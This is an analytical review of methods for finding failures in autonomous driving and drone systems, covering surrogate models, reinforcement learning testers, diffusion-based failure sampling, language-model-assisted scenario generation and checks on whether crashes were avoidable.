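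Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, used a small neural network instead of a simulator to predict how close a drone will come to two boxes, given ten numbers that describe the boxes' size, position and rotation. Shrinah and colleagues trained and checked the network on 2,716 simulations of a single straight flight. To test another mission, they shift and rotate one leg of its route until it lines up with that flight. The network can then score boxes around the new leg without further training.

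The tester first generates random layouts for 100 rounds and keeps those with the smallest predicted clearance. For another 100 rounds, it swaps in layouts that make the collection more varied if the network predicts a clearance below the competition's 1.5-metre limit. It runs the full simulator only after both stages.

Of 900 simulations guided by the surrogate on three missions, 375 (42%) brought the drone within 1.5 metres of a box, compared with about 10% for the random generator that had produced the training data. That comparison leaves out the simulations needed for training, which bring the total to 3,616. If the random generator also reached about 10% on the new missions, that many random simulations would have found about 353 dangerous layouts. The surrogate therefore found only slightly more than random search would have. It moved ahead after roughly 830 guided simulations, and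 its lead would grow with every further mission.

Shrinah and colleagues did not enter this tester in the competitions, so its rankings are unofficial. They scored it under each year's rules against the published entries, and it came first for 2024 and 2025 and second for 2026. The comparison covers only the three missions common to all years, and 42 of TUMB's 52 points in 2024 came from other missions. The tester's 2,716 training simulations also did not count towards the budget, which was 200 simulations per mission in 2024 and 100 in the later years. For 2026, the organisers at ICST, a software testing conference, ranked their entrants separately from those at the partner workshop, but the new comparison ranks them together.

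The network's predictions were much worse on the three new missions, where its typical error was between 0.71 and 1.46 metres, compared with 0.50 metres on the original flight. Those errors are large against a limit of 1.5 metres. The error was smallest on the one mission that crosses the obstacle area only once. On the other two, the drone could pass the same boxes on more than one leg, and the network had never been trained on such flights. The final simulations catch false alarms, but they cannot recover dangerous layouts that the network rejected.

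The tests also lacked variety in flight paths, where it mattered most. Under the 2026 rules, the tester's box layouts were the most varied on all three missions, but its flight paths ranked third of four for variety on one mission and last on the other two. The leading tool scored about 9 to 16 times higher on path variety. Shrinah and colleagues suspect that the boxes caused only slight detours because they were small and their placement was restricted, but they have not tested that explanation.

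How a tester searches the surrogate also matters. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with DreamTest, which predicts failures by predicting how whole runs unfold, the simplest method was to score 3,000 random configurations and run the top 50. On the parking task, following the predictor's gradient from recorded failures found more than twice as many new failures as this simple ranking. On the driving task, simple ranking found about 2.6 times as many as the gradient search and 3.2 times as many as a genetic algorithm. Those two searches used much of their budget finding recorded failures again.

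### Search and reinforcement learning on the same roads

Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, compared the cross-entropy method with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. The tester drove a car in front of several others and had to make them crash into each other while staying safe itself. The cars behind used adaptive cruise control and a standard rule for changing lanes. The table gives averages over four repetitions, with the hourly rates calculated from the reported times.

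| Road | Method | Failures per 1,000 runs | Seconds per run | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single-lane platoon | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
| Single-lane platoon | Soft actor-critic | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Multi-lane road | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Multi-lane road | Soft actor-critic | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

Each method found more failures per run on one of the two roads. Search found about ten times as many failures per hour as the learned tester in the platoon and two and a half times as many on the multi-lane road. Chang and colleagues don't report the learned tester's training time, so its hourly rates may be too high.

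The multi-lane result could change in another simulator. The learned tester found 31% more failures per run than the search, but its runs took 3.3 times as long. It would find more failures in the same amount of time only if its runs took less than 1.3 times as long. If most of the extra time came from reading sensors and choosing an action at every step, that overhead would matter less in a simulator where each step is already slow.

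The two methods also had different tasks. Cross-entropy filled in the numbers of a hand-written behaviour template, which Chang and colleagues think may partly explain its success in the platoon. The learned tester had to work out its throttle and steering from 346 numbers of laser-scanner data. Its reward gave little help, because the steps before the end earned points for speed and forward progress, and the end of the run counted only as a success or a failure, so a near miss earned nothing extra. The comparison therefore shows that a good template can beat learning, but it is weaker evidence of how a learned tester would do with a better reward.

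*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on more similar tasks. Each method controlled one car on a two-lane highway, with five possible actions at each of up to 40 steps, and aimed to make another car crash. A collision counted as valid only if the controlled car had left the other a safe distance. A genetic algorithm that searched for a fixed sequence of actions found more valid failures than random actions did. It also beat a reinforcement learning tester whose reward treated all collisions alike. But when the reward favoured valid collisions, the learned tester beat the genetic algorithm on both driving systems under test.

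This is unsurprising when a scenario has 40 steps, because there are $5^{40}$, or about $10^{28}$, possible sequences, and a sequence that works against one reaction from the other car may fail against another. The learned tester needed only a rule for what to do given the positions and speeds of two cars.

Combining a learned tester with direct search gave the best results. Dynasto used three quarters of its budget to train a policy and recorded the action sequences that caused valid failures. A genetic algorithm then used the rest to replay those sequences from different starting positions, speeds and lanes, searching over only 11 numbers. This found 60% to 70% more valid failures than using the whole budget on the policy. Some of the gain came from a wider range of starts, because the policy had trained on a narrow one. The search also contributed, and on one of the two systems it found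 31% more failures than choosing the new starts at random.

### Choosing for a particular system

Direct search is the better first choice when about a dozen numbers describe the scenario and the simulator returns a graded score. The successful searches used 7 numbers at the junctions, 10 with the drone and 11 in Dynasto's second stage. Engineers can sometimes make a larger problem small enough for direct search by changing the disturbances less often. If the crosswalk tester held each choice for ten steps, it would need 30 numbers instead of 300, but it would miss any failure that depends on a quicker change. Corso and colleagues describe a method that also searches over how finely to divide the run.

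A learned policy becomes more attractive than direct search as the interaction gets longer and the right action depends more on what the system under test has just done. It also better handles randomness that the tester doesn't control.

Slow simulation can make a learned tester impractical. Koren and colleagues' learned tester took 800,000 simulator steps on the simple crosswalk. At the nine seconds per step they later measured in DriveSim, that would take more than 80 days without parallel machines. Bayesian optimisation or a surrogate model makes more sense when only a few hundred runs are available, as in the drone competition. If each run takes seconds, a genetic algorithm or the cross-entropy method is simpler and can make use of thousands of runs.

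When the software is updated, replaying an old list takes one run and shows whether a known failure is still there. If the new version reacts slightly differently, however, the list may miss a failure that a policy could still reach by adjusting. Policies don't always transfer either; the ship tester, for example, did poorly against changed software.

A surrogate can also carry over, as DreamTest's ranking did from training records to the finished agents, and tests of the new version can correct it. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, train a failure predictor on one agent and keep correcting it while they test another. They draw test situations from

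$$q(s) = \epsilon\, p(s) + (1-\epsilon)\, p\big(s \mid f(s) > f_{\text{th}}\big),$$

where $p$ is the natural distribution, $f(s)$ is the predicted failure probability and $f_{\text{th}}$ is a threshold. Most tests go to situations that the predictor considers risky, and a share $\epsilon$ follows the natural distribution. After a set number of tests, the predictor trains again on the new results. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, a fault that is new in this version and that the old predictor rates as safe will still turn up, but only a tenth as often as in random testing.

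## Can generative and language models stand in for the missing expert?

The cross-entropy method moves a set of bell curves towards failure, but some failures don't fit a bell curve. If a balanced pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, a single curve can only centre on one side or settle in between, where the pendulum stays up. A diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, can represent both sides. For testing, its training examples are lists of disturbances instead of images. Training adds random noise to each example in many small steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to undo each step. To generate a new list, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

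Engineers in this setting lack the thousands of recorded failures they could otherwise train a generative model to imitate. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use the model itself to collect failures for training.

### Growing failures from ordinary runs

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, describe a method called DiFS that can start without a single failure. It needs a simulator, a model $p(\mathbf{x})$ of how likely each disturbance is, and a robustness score that drops to a known level $r_{\text{fail}}$ when a run fails. The loop works as follows:

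1. Draw a batch of disturbance lists from $p(\mathbf{x})$, simulate them and record each run's robustness.
2. Set a threshold that a fixed share of the batch, usually the worst half, falls below.
3. Train the diffusion model on the lists and their scores, so that it can produce a list for any robustness an engineer requests.
4. Request values spread evenly between $r_{\text{fail}}$ and the threshold, and simulate the lists that the model produces.
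5. Tighten the threshold using the new batch, add the results to the data, retrain on the runs below the old threshold, and return to step 4.

At the crosswalk, half of the first batch might miss the pedestrian by less than three metres. The next batch would target misses between zero and three metres, and if half of those came within one metre, that would become the new threshold. The loop stops when the chosen share of a batch fails.

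One of the test systems was a simulated Moon lander with noisy readings of its position and tilt. It missed its landing pad about once in 1.8 million runs, so a first batch of 10,000 had roughly a 0.6% chance of containing a failure. After 100,000 runs in total, 67% of the lists that DiFS produced made the lander miss. To check whether these failures were representative, Delecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 failures by random sampling, which took two billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core.

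The table compares DiFS with the cross-entropy method and with adaptive stress testing (AST) by reinforcement learning, on the lander and a system that stops an F-16 fighter from flying into the ground. Coverage is the share of randomly collected failures with at least one generated run nearby.

| System | Method | Runs that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lander (400 numbers) | DiFS | 67% | 0.88 |
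| Lander (400 numbers) | Cross-entropy | 0% | none |
| Lander (400 numbers) | AST | 91% | 0.03 |
| F-16 (1,200 numbers) | DiFS | 69% | 0.98 |
| F-16 (1,200 numbers) | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.34 |
| F-16 (1,200 numbers) | AST | 41% | 0.002 |

AST's low coverage is expected, because it is designed to find the single most likely failure. Its 41% on the F-16 averages five training runs that varied so widely that some must have failed almost always and others almost never. The cross-entropy method was much faster than DiFS, at 0.7 hours versus 7.6 on the F-16, but it reproduced only a third of the known failures.

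These results are strong for scenarios with so many free parameters, although the systems under test were simple controllers from public benchmarks. Like the direct search methods, DiFS needs a graded score to guide it.

A subtler weakness is that the natural probabilities affect training only through the first batch. Later batches come from the model, and the algorithm applies no importance weights to correct them, so an error in one round can carry into the next round's training data. The coverage figures suggest this did little harm here, but measuring coverage required a large random sample of failures, which an engineer would not have for a system that needs a method like this.

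### One junction, four directions

DiFS assumes that every run begins in the same situation. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* by also giving the model the starting positions and speeds. In their test, a car enters a four-way junction from the south while another vehicle arrives from one of the four roads. The tester controls four errors in the car's measurements of the other vehicle at each of 23 moments.

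The training failures came from the study's own simulations, not from crash records or driving logs. The first batch used ordinary random sensor errors. In each later round, Wang and colleagues kept the tenth of runs in which the vehicles came closest, retrained the model on runs at least that close, and used it to generate the next batch. They trained a separate model for each road.

| Other vehicle comes from | Random runs that crash | Diffusion | Cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
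|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| South | 0.00015% | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | none |
| North | 0.076% | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The diffusion model covered more of the known failures than the cross-entropy method in every case, by a factor of about two wherever cross-entropy found any. Its advantage in producing crashes was much less consistent. When the other vehicle came from the south, the diffusion model made crashes about 150,000 times as common as in random runs, while cross-entropy found none. When the vehicle came from the north, the diffusion model made crashes six times as common after 90 hours of training, while cross-entropy made them 17 times as common in about a third of the time.

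In three of the four cases, more than 98% of the diffusion model's runs ended safely. Its coverage of 0.43 from the west means that more than half of the known failures had no generated run close to them. Wang and colleagues set the sensor noise to give a reasonable failure rate, so the crash rates apply to the test problem, not to a real car.

### Tilting a learned model towards failure

DiFS retrains its diffusion model in every round, and the result is useful for only one safety property. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, train the model once on ordinary runs and steer it afterwards. Their model learns the joint distribution $p_\theta(x, y)$ of an input $x$, such as a sequence of throttle and brake commands, and the trace $y$, which records how the system responds. DiffTilt then samples from

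$$p_\beta(x,y) = \frac{p_\theta(x,y)\, e^{\beta S(x,y)}}{Z(\beta)},$$

where $S$ is a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure, $\beta$ sets how strongly the score counts, and $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Of all the distributions with the same average score, it is the one that departs least from the original model.

A second network learns the score $S$ from 4 to 16 initial simulations. At each denoising step, the gradient of $S$ steers the diffusion model towards higher scores. The tester picks one of the resulting inputs, runs it in the real simulator and stops if the system fails. Otherwise it adds the result to the training data for $S$ and tries again. Because the simulator receives only the input, an error in the predicted trace can waste a run but cannot create a false failure.

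Khandait and colleagues argue that tilting can beat methods that choose an input and then let the model supply a matching trace. Suppose a failure requires an input that occurs 1% of the time and a response that follows that input 1% of the time, so it happens once in 10,000 runs. A tester that always picked the right input would still see a failure only once in 100 runs, because it doesn't control the response. Tilting makes both the input and the response more likely.

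If $p$ is the original failure probability and every failure scores at least $m$ higher than every safe run, the failure probability after tilting is

$$P_\beta(\text{failure}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\, e^{-\beta m}} .$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000 and $m = 1$, a $\beta$ of 5 guarantees that at least 1.5% of samples are failures, and a $\beta$ of 10 raises that minimum to 69%. No real score separates failures from safe runs so cleanly. A weaker theorem shows that tilting still helps if failures tend to score higher than safe runs across the whole range of scores. If safe runs get more weight on average, tilting makes failures rarer.

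The argument from two rare events is limited because it counts failures drawn from the learned model, not from the real system. If the real system responds randomly to an input, the tester can sample a failing response from the model but cannot make the simulator produce it. If the input determines the response, there is no second rare event. Khandait and colleagues acknowledge that tilting then amounts to importance sampling over inputs, and their experiments are of this kind. The practical benefit in this case is that the model's predicted trace gives the search a gradient, which a black-box simulator does not provide.

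FReaK, a leading falsification tool, fits a linear approximation to the system and searches it for violations. In a comparison with DiffTilt on ten rules for an automatic gearbox, FReaK found a violation in every run, using fewer than nine simulations on average. DiffTilt never found a violation for three of the rules and usually needed more simulations for the others. For two of those three, the robustness score depends on which gear is engaged, which means many different inputs get the same score and the gradient is close to zero.

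DiffTilt did better on some rules for a line of five cars. For the rule that all neighbouring cars must stay more than 7.5 units apart, it found a violation in every run with 10 to 18 simulations, compared with 110 for FReaK. On another rule, it succeeded in only two or three runs out of ten, while FReaK succeeded in all ten. The paper points out that DiffTilt's successful runs needed far fewer simulations, but DiffTilt was limited to 34 to 46 simulations per run, so the average for its successful runs could include only quick ones.

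DiffTilt's clearest gains came in tests on a truck with a trailer, where the "failure" it searched for was a successful drive to a target position. It succeeded in all ten runs of each of the six versions. FReaK matched it in the two parking versions but had one, one, three and eight successes in the other four. Part of the difference comes from a better surrogate reward, because DiffTilt could use a detailed measure of progress towards the target, while FReaK had to work from the formal rule.

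The simulation counts also leave out the 4,000 input-and-trace pairs used to train the diffusion model. With 500 pairs, DiffTilt failed completely in two of the truck versions. If each pair takes one simulation to produce, saving 100 simulations per rule, as in the best car example, would offset the training simulations after about 40 rules. That could suit a company that checks many rules on one system, but not an engineer who has only one rule to check. Someone also has to choose $\beta$, which Khandait and colleagues set to 10, 20 or 100 for different systems after a rough search.

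### Language models that choose the attacker

A language model is trained on a large amount of text about traffic in general, so it might suggest where to look for dangerous scenarios before the first simulation, whereas a diffusion model learns this from simulations of one particular system. *LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie et al., 2025) uses a language model to choose which vehicles in a recorded traffic scene should act as adversaries to the car under test.

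The language model writes a short program that ranks the surrounding vehicles as possible attackers. The simulator measures how often the chosen vehicles cause a collision, and the language model uses that success rate to critique and revise the program. A separate traffic-forecasting model, not the language model, proposes paths for each attacker, and a formula picks the path most likely to end in a collision.

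In one scene, the car under test is about to turn left across oncoming traffic. The rule that selects the vehicle with the shortest time to collision made a vehicle entering from the right the attacker, and the attack failed. The language model's program chose the oncoming vehicle and caused a crash. Over all the test scenes, a single attacker chosen by the program hit a trained driving policy 45.0% of the time, compared with 37.9% for the time-to-collision rule and 22.1% for a random choice. With five attackers, the program and the best rival rule both reached 54.8%, as expected when most of the relevant vehicles are already attacking.

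The language model had only 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so these figures are weak evidence of what a leading model could do. Mei and colleagues also did not compare it with an ordinary search that adjusts a ranking formula using the same success rate, so it is unclear how much the model's knowledge of traffic mattered.

### SPHINX and the case for explaining first

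LLM-attacker's feedback is a single number, the share of attacks that succeed. In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that such a number omits too much about why a policy fails. Two collisions can get the same score even if the driving policy detected the other vehicle too late in one and had its attention on road markings in the other. A tester that looks only for high scores may keep finding one of these weaknesses, and retraining the policy on those scenarios may not fix the other.

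SPHINX therefore examines how the policy reached its decisions before it creates a new scenario. For each camera frame $t$, it collects four kinds of evidence:

- A heat map of the image regions that most influenced the decision. An existing explanation method computes it from the policy's internal activity.
- The mismatch $\Gamma_t$, which is the share of the heat map that falls outside relevant areas such as lanes and vehicles. If 70% of it lies on buildings and sky, $\Gamma_t$ is 0.7.
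- The uncertainty $U_t$, which measures how much the steering, throttle and brake commands vary when the policy processes the frame several times with small random changes.
- The instability $\Delta_t$, which is the size of the change in the commands since the previous frame.

A weighted sum of the last three marks the frames that deserve attention:

$$\rho_t = \lambda_g \Gamma_t + \lambda_u U_t + \lambda_\Delta \Delta_t .$$

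SPHINX groups neighbouring frames with high values and passes each group to a vision-language model that acts as a critic. The model labels the behaviour reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable and writes a diagnosis covering the type of failure, the visual evidence, the control pattern and the other road users involved.

A language model then turns the diagnosis into a plan for a new scenario, and a compiler converts the plan into a simulator program. SPHINX accepts the scenario only if it runs without errors, it obeys the laws of physics, the other traffic follows the rules, and it still provokes the diagnosed failure. It repairs or discards the rest. The driving policy then trains on its original data together with the new scenarios, and the cycle can repeat.

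Do and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle driving the wrong way towards the car. The original policy kept the throttle slightly open and steered almost straight. It braked fully only in the last frame shown, which was too late. The critic labelled this behaviour hesitant. SPHINX split the problem into four parts: the car did not slow down on approach, its attention was spread over the road and buildings, it didn't commit to a manoeuvre, and it didn't treat the visible vehicle as a threat. SPHINX then generated training data for each part. The retrained policy released the throttle and braked at about 40% of full force throughout the frames shown.

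SPHINX may miss some failures because of how it chooses frames. The sum rises when the policy is uncertain, erratic or focused on the wrong place, so a policy that focuses on the right vehicle but drives smoothly and confidently into it could score low on all three. SPHINX also needs access to the policy's internal activity, so it would not work on a supplier's sealed software, which the black-box methods described earlier can test.

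### SPHINX's results

Do and colleagues retrained four driving policies with scenarios from SPHINX, LLM-attacker and ChatScene, which turns written descriptions of traffic into simulator programs. They then tested the policies on sudden cut-ins, sudden braking, parked vehicles pulling out, collisions at junctions and wrong-way drivers. The table gives the average percentage of scenarios that each policy completed without a collision or other violation.

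| Driving policy | Before retraining | ChatScene | LLM-attacker | SPHINX |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DAVE-2 | 22.1 | 41.9 | 57.5 | 85.7 |
| TransFuser | 31.0 | 49.8 | 65.3 | 88.3 |
| TCP | 37.1 | 54.4 | 70.1 | 93.4 |
| RAP-ResNet | 30.8 | 52.9 | 68.2 | 92.1 |

SPHINX came first for every policy and every type of scenario. Do and colleagues attribute the gap to better scenarios, arguing that every policy was tested on the same set. But they built that set by pooling critical scenarios generated by the three methods. They don't report how many came from each method or whether they kept the test scenarios out of the training data. If a large share came from SPHINX, its policies had an advantage because they had been trained on similar scenarios, or even the same ones.

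The experiment also doesn't test SPHINX without the diagnosis, for example by keeping the same critic, planner and number of scenarios but giving the planner a diagnosis from a different failure. If that version did nearly as well, the benefit would come from more varied scenarios, not from understanding the policy. Success after retraining measures how much a driver improved, so it is only indirect evidence of how many distinct faults the tester found.

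### A diagnosis can be plausible and false

A vision-language model can write a convincing explanation of nearly any crash, but the explanation may be wrong. For example, it might attribute a crash to the policy attending to a building instead of the oncoming vehicle. That explanation could match the heat map even if something else caused the crash.

Do and colleagues tested their explanations by covering parts of the image in a sequence of 13 frames. Covering the regions that the heat map highlighted changed the policy's steering, while covering the same number of randomly placed patches hardly affected it. This is reasonable evidence that the highlighted regions mattered in those frames. But one short sequence is a very small sample, and random patches often land on parts of the image that don't matter for driving. Covering other vehicles or stretches of road that the heat map did not highlight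 would have been a harder test.

More importantly, the masking experiment tests only the heat map, not the critic's written claims about hesitation, misjudged threats and missing plans. SPHINX does verify that a new scenario provokes the diagnosed failure, but the paper suggests scoring this by comparing the original diagnosis with a new critique of the new run. If the first diagnosis was wrong, the second could be wrong in the same way.

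The crash is still valid if the diagnosis is false, because the simulator determines whether the car collided. But a false diagnosis can waste simulations on the wrong kind of scene, and it may do more damage if engineers use it to decide what to fix. They could check a diagnosis by changing only the cause it names. If the building distracted the policy, removing only the building should make the policy brake earlier.

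### Comparisons in place of absolute rewards

Another way to train a tester comes from work on language models. Developers often improve a chatbot by showing it pairs of answers with the better one marked, since people find it easier to compare two answers than to score each one. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, a system that applies this idea to attacks on a driving policy.

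ADV-0 starts with a model $G_{\text{ref}}$ trained on ordinary traffic, which proposes several paths for another vehicle. It estimates the total reward, or return, that the driver under test would earn against each path. The path with the lower return is the better attack. A copy of the model, $G$, then learns from pairs of a better path $Y_w$ and a worse path $Y_l$ by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{G(Y_w)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_w)} - \log\frac{G(Y_l)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_l)}\right]\right),$$

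where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from zero to one and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls when $G$ makes the better attack more probable, relative to ordinary traffic, and the worse one less so.

Suppose three paths would leave the driver with returns of 45, 40 and 5. The third wins both of its comparisons, and it would win them just the same if a crash cost the driver 10,000 points. The generator therefore avoids the huge, noisy updates that such a penalty can cause in reinforcement learning. In theory, it approaches the distribution

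$$G^*(Y) \propto G_{\text{ref}}(Y)\, e^{-J(Y)/\tau},$$

where $J(Y)$ is the driver's return against path $Y$. This is the exponential tilting that DiffTilt uses, with the driver's low return as the score. Comparing two paths cancels the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, which would be very hard to compute.

A score still decides each comparison, with no person involved. To save time, ADV-0 checks each candidate path geometrically against routes the driver recently took in the same scene, instead of simulating every candidate. In tests against a driver that could react to the attack, this shortcut ordered 80% of pairs correctly. The driver's old routes can't show how it would respond to a new manoeuvre, and some failures depend on that response.

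ADV-0 made a trained driving policy crash in 40.7% of scenes, compared with 37.6% for SEAL and 36.8% for CAT, the two path-ranking methods described earlier. A hand-written attack caused crashes in 69.6% of scenes. Because the driver's return also includes progress and comfort, ADV-0 found failures that a collision score would miss, such as stalling at a junction or leaving the route.

Most of the drivers' improvement came from training against harmful paths picked from a fixed traffic model, and preference learning added a smaller gain. Averaged over six learning algorithms and five kinds of test traffic, policies trained only on recorded traffic crashed in 32.0% of runs. Training against ADV-0 with path picking alone reduced this to 25.8%, and adding preference learning reduced it to 24.0%. That last drop of 1.8 percentage points is smaller than the typical variation between training runs,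 about 2.4 to 3.1 points, but averaging over many runs makes it more credible than this comparison suggests.

Learning from comparisons makes a tester less sensitive to the size of its rewards, but the tester still needs a graded signal. ADV-0 discards any pair of paths whose estimated returns are too close together, so it learns nothing when all the paths look equally harmless.

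## Are the failures found realistic, avoidable and varied?

A tester can reach a high crash rate just by ramming the car or repeating one trick. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that a high collision rate is necessary, but a test is valid only if engineers can attribute the collision to the system under test. Otherwise the results mix crashes the car should have avoided with crashes no reasonable driver could have prevented.

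### Assigning blame with driving rules

In the crosswalk scenario, adaptive stress testing (AST) counts a pedestrian running into a stopped car as a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) changes the reward so that a collision counts only if the car drove improperly beforehand. It defines improper driving using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them.

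RSS starts from a minimum safe distance. For a car moving at speed $v_1$ behind something moving the same way at $v_2$, the distance is

$$d = \left[\, v_1 t_r + \tfrac{1}{2} a\, t_r^2 + \frac{(v_1 + a\, t_r)^2}{2 b_{\min}} - \frac{v_2^2}{2 b_{\max}} \right]_+ .$$

Here $t_r$ is the response time, $a$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration before it responds, $b_{\min}$ is the braking it must then apply, and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking available to the vehicle in front. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before responding, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the distance the vehicle in front covers while stopping. A negative total counts as zero.

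Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero, because their simulated car reacts without delay, and the required braking to 0.7 times gravity. A pedestrian crossing at right angles has no speed along the road, so a car at 25 miles per hour needs a gap of 9.1 metres, or 15.6 metres if the response time is half a second. They warn that engineers should choose these values carefully because the values affect which failures the tester finds.

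A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance. The situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short, and what the car must do depends on which one became too short last. If the pedestrian was already in the lane and the car then came too close along the road, the car must brake. If the car was already close and the pedestrian then moved sideways into its path, the car only has to avoid moving sideways towards her.

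A car is therefore blameless if a pedestrian walks into its side as it passes. Under this subset of the rules, a car travelling at 25 miles per hour is also blameless if a pedestrian steps out eight metres ahead and the car doesn't brake at all, even though braking would soften the impact.

To turn the rules into a reward, Corso and colleagues compute the share of time steps in which the car behaved improperly. A collision earns the full reward for a failure only if this share exceeds a threshold. The same share replaces the distance term for runs without a qualifying collision, on the assumption that improper driving tends to lead to one. (The printed formula subtracts the share, which would steer the tester away from improper driving. Their explanation requires adding it.)

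The comparison used 1,000 runs from each of two testers, one trained with the ordinary reward and one with the new reward. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new reward, every collision involved some improper driving, and in most the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, the car failed to stop for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

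The result is partly circular because the same score served as both the reward and the measure of success. The example also shows that a car can break a rule without having a fault that engineers can fix. The car failed to stop because of sensor errors, which the tester controls. RSS compares the car's behaviour with the pedestrian's true position, so a car that responded correctly to false measurements still counts as at fault. Whether the failure matters depends on how plausible those errors are.

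### Limits on what the tester may do

A simpler remedy is to remove the actions that cause unavoidable crashes. In *ARC*, a follow-up to their highway study, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) kept the lead car's speed between 12 and 30 metres per second and its acceleration between −6 and 2 metres per second squared. They chose these limits so that the car behind could prevent every collision, and any collision would therefore show a mistake by that car.

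A calculation supports this for a follower that keeps its intended two-second gap, which is 60 metres at 30 metres per second. Suppose the road is so slippery that the follower can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, and it starts braking a second late. If the lead car brakes as hard as it can to 12 metres per second, the gap shrinks by about 32 metres, leaving about 28 metres.

Retraining provides some further evidence that most of the crashes were avoidable. After Kuutti and colleagues trained the follower against several testers at once, it had up to 90% fewer collisions with new testers.

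Such limits also exclude real hazards. A lead car that never slows below 12 metres per second cannot stop, so this tester could not have found TransFuser's weakness with stationary vehicles that partly block the lane.

*Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) limits the tester to six whole manoeuvres, such as a lane change or emergency braking, and leaves the steering to the simulator's autopilot. It also places each vehicle on a suitable road at a safe distance from the others, and caps its speed. These rules prevent vehicles from driving on the wrong side of the road or appearing directly in front of the car, but they also exclude any failure that depends on another driver breaking them.

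### Checking whether an escape existed

Fixed limits apply to every situation alike, whereas the same manoeuvre can be harmless at one distance and inescapable at another. Engineers can instead check each collision separately. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) samples the car's motion during the last two seconds before impact and calls the collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had at least 5 metres of room to one side or more clear road ahead than

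$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5 ,$$

with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. At 25 miles per hour, that is 11.1 metres.

The test is easy to compute, but it can count unavoidable collisions as avoidable and vice versa. If a pedestrian jumps off the kerb one second before impact, the collision counts as avoidable because the road was clear a second earlier, even though the car had no reason to brake then. A car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary lorry is 60 metres away two seconds before impact but needs 70.7 metres to stop. If it has no room to swerve, the collision counts as unavoidable, even if the lorry had been in plain view for ten seconds. *Teach-to-Crash* describes the resulting rate as weak evidence that a scenario exposes a correctable fault.

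Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, build the check into the tester's training. They define a violation $h(s)$ that is negative while the car keeps more than a set distance from other vehicles and positive when it comes closer. The value of a state is then

$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t}\, h(s_t).$$

The formula finds the value at the worst moment under each policy $\pi$ the car could follow from $s$, then takes the lowest of these values. If the result is zero or less, at least one policy keeps the car safe. The states where this holds form the largest feasible region.

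Watching a single car drive shows only the escapes that car would find. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a network to estimate $V^*$ from recorded runs by several driving programs. While the car stays inside the region, the tester earns its usual reward for attacking. Once the car leaves the region, or is about to, the tester is trained instead to bring it back towards safety.

The table compares FREA with a tester that has no such restriction and with one that receives a fixed penalty whenever the car leaves the region. The infeasible ratio measures how often the car was outside the region.

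| Tester | Collisions, Town05 | Infeasible ratio, Town05 | Collisions, Town02 | Infeasible ratio, Town02 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrestricted | 37.5% | 35.6% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
| Fixed penalty | 11.3% | 34.9% | 24.3% | 45.4% |
| FREA | 5.0% | 31.1% | 5.7% | 27.2% |

Chen and colleagues count the drop in collisions as a success, but it is unclear how many of the prevented collisions were unavoidable. In Town05, FREA caused 87% fewer collisions than the unrestricted tester, while the infeasible ratio fell by only an eighth. "Infeasible" here means that the car could not avoid coming too close to another vehicle, which is milder than a crash, so the remaining ratio of about 30% is less alarming than it looks. Chen and colleagues also report that they had too little data, which makes the estimated region change with the training settings, and that FREA's vehicles tend to break traffic rules.

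A third approach has an expert driver attempt the scenario. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) call a scenario solvable if at least one policy can get through it safely. Nobody can try every policy, so they use a rule-based expert that knows in advance where the other vehicles will go. A scenario counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route. They then train the generator of attacking paths on pairs of solvable and unsolvable paths, using the same kind of comparison loss as ADV-0.

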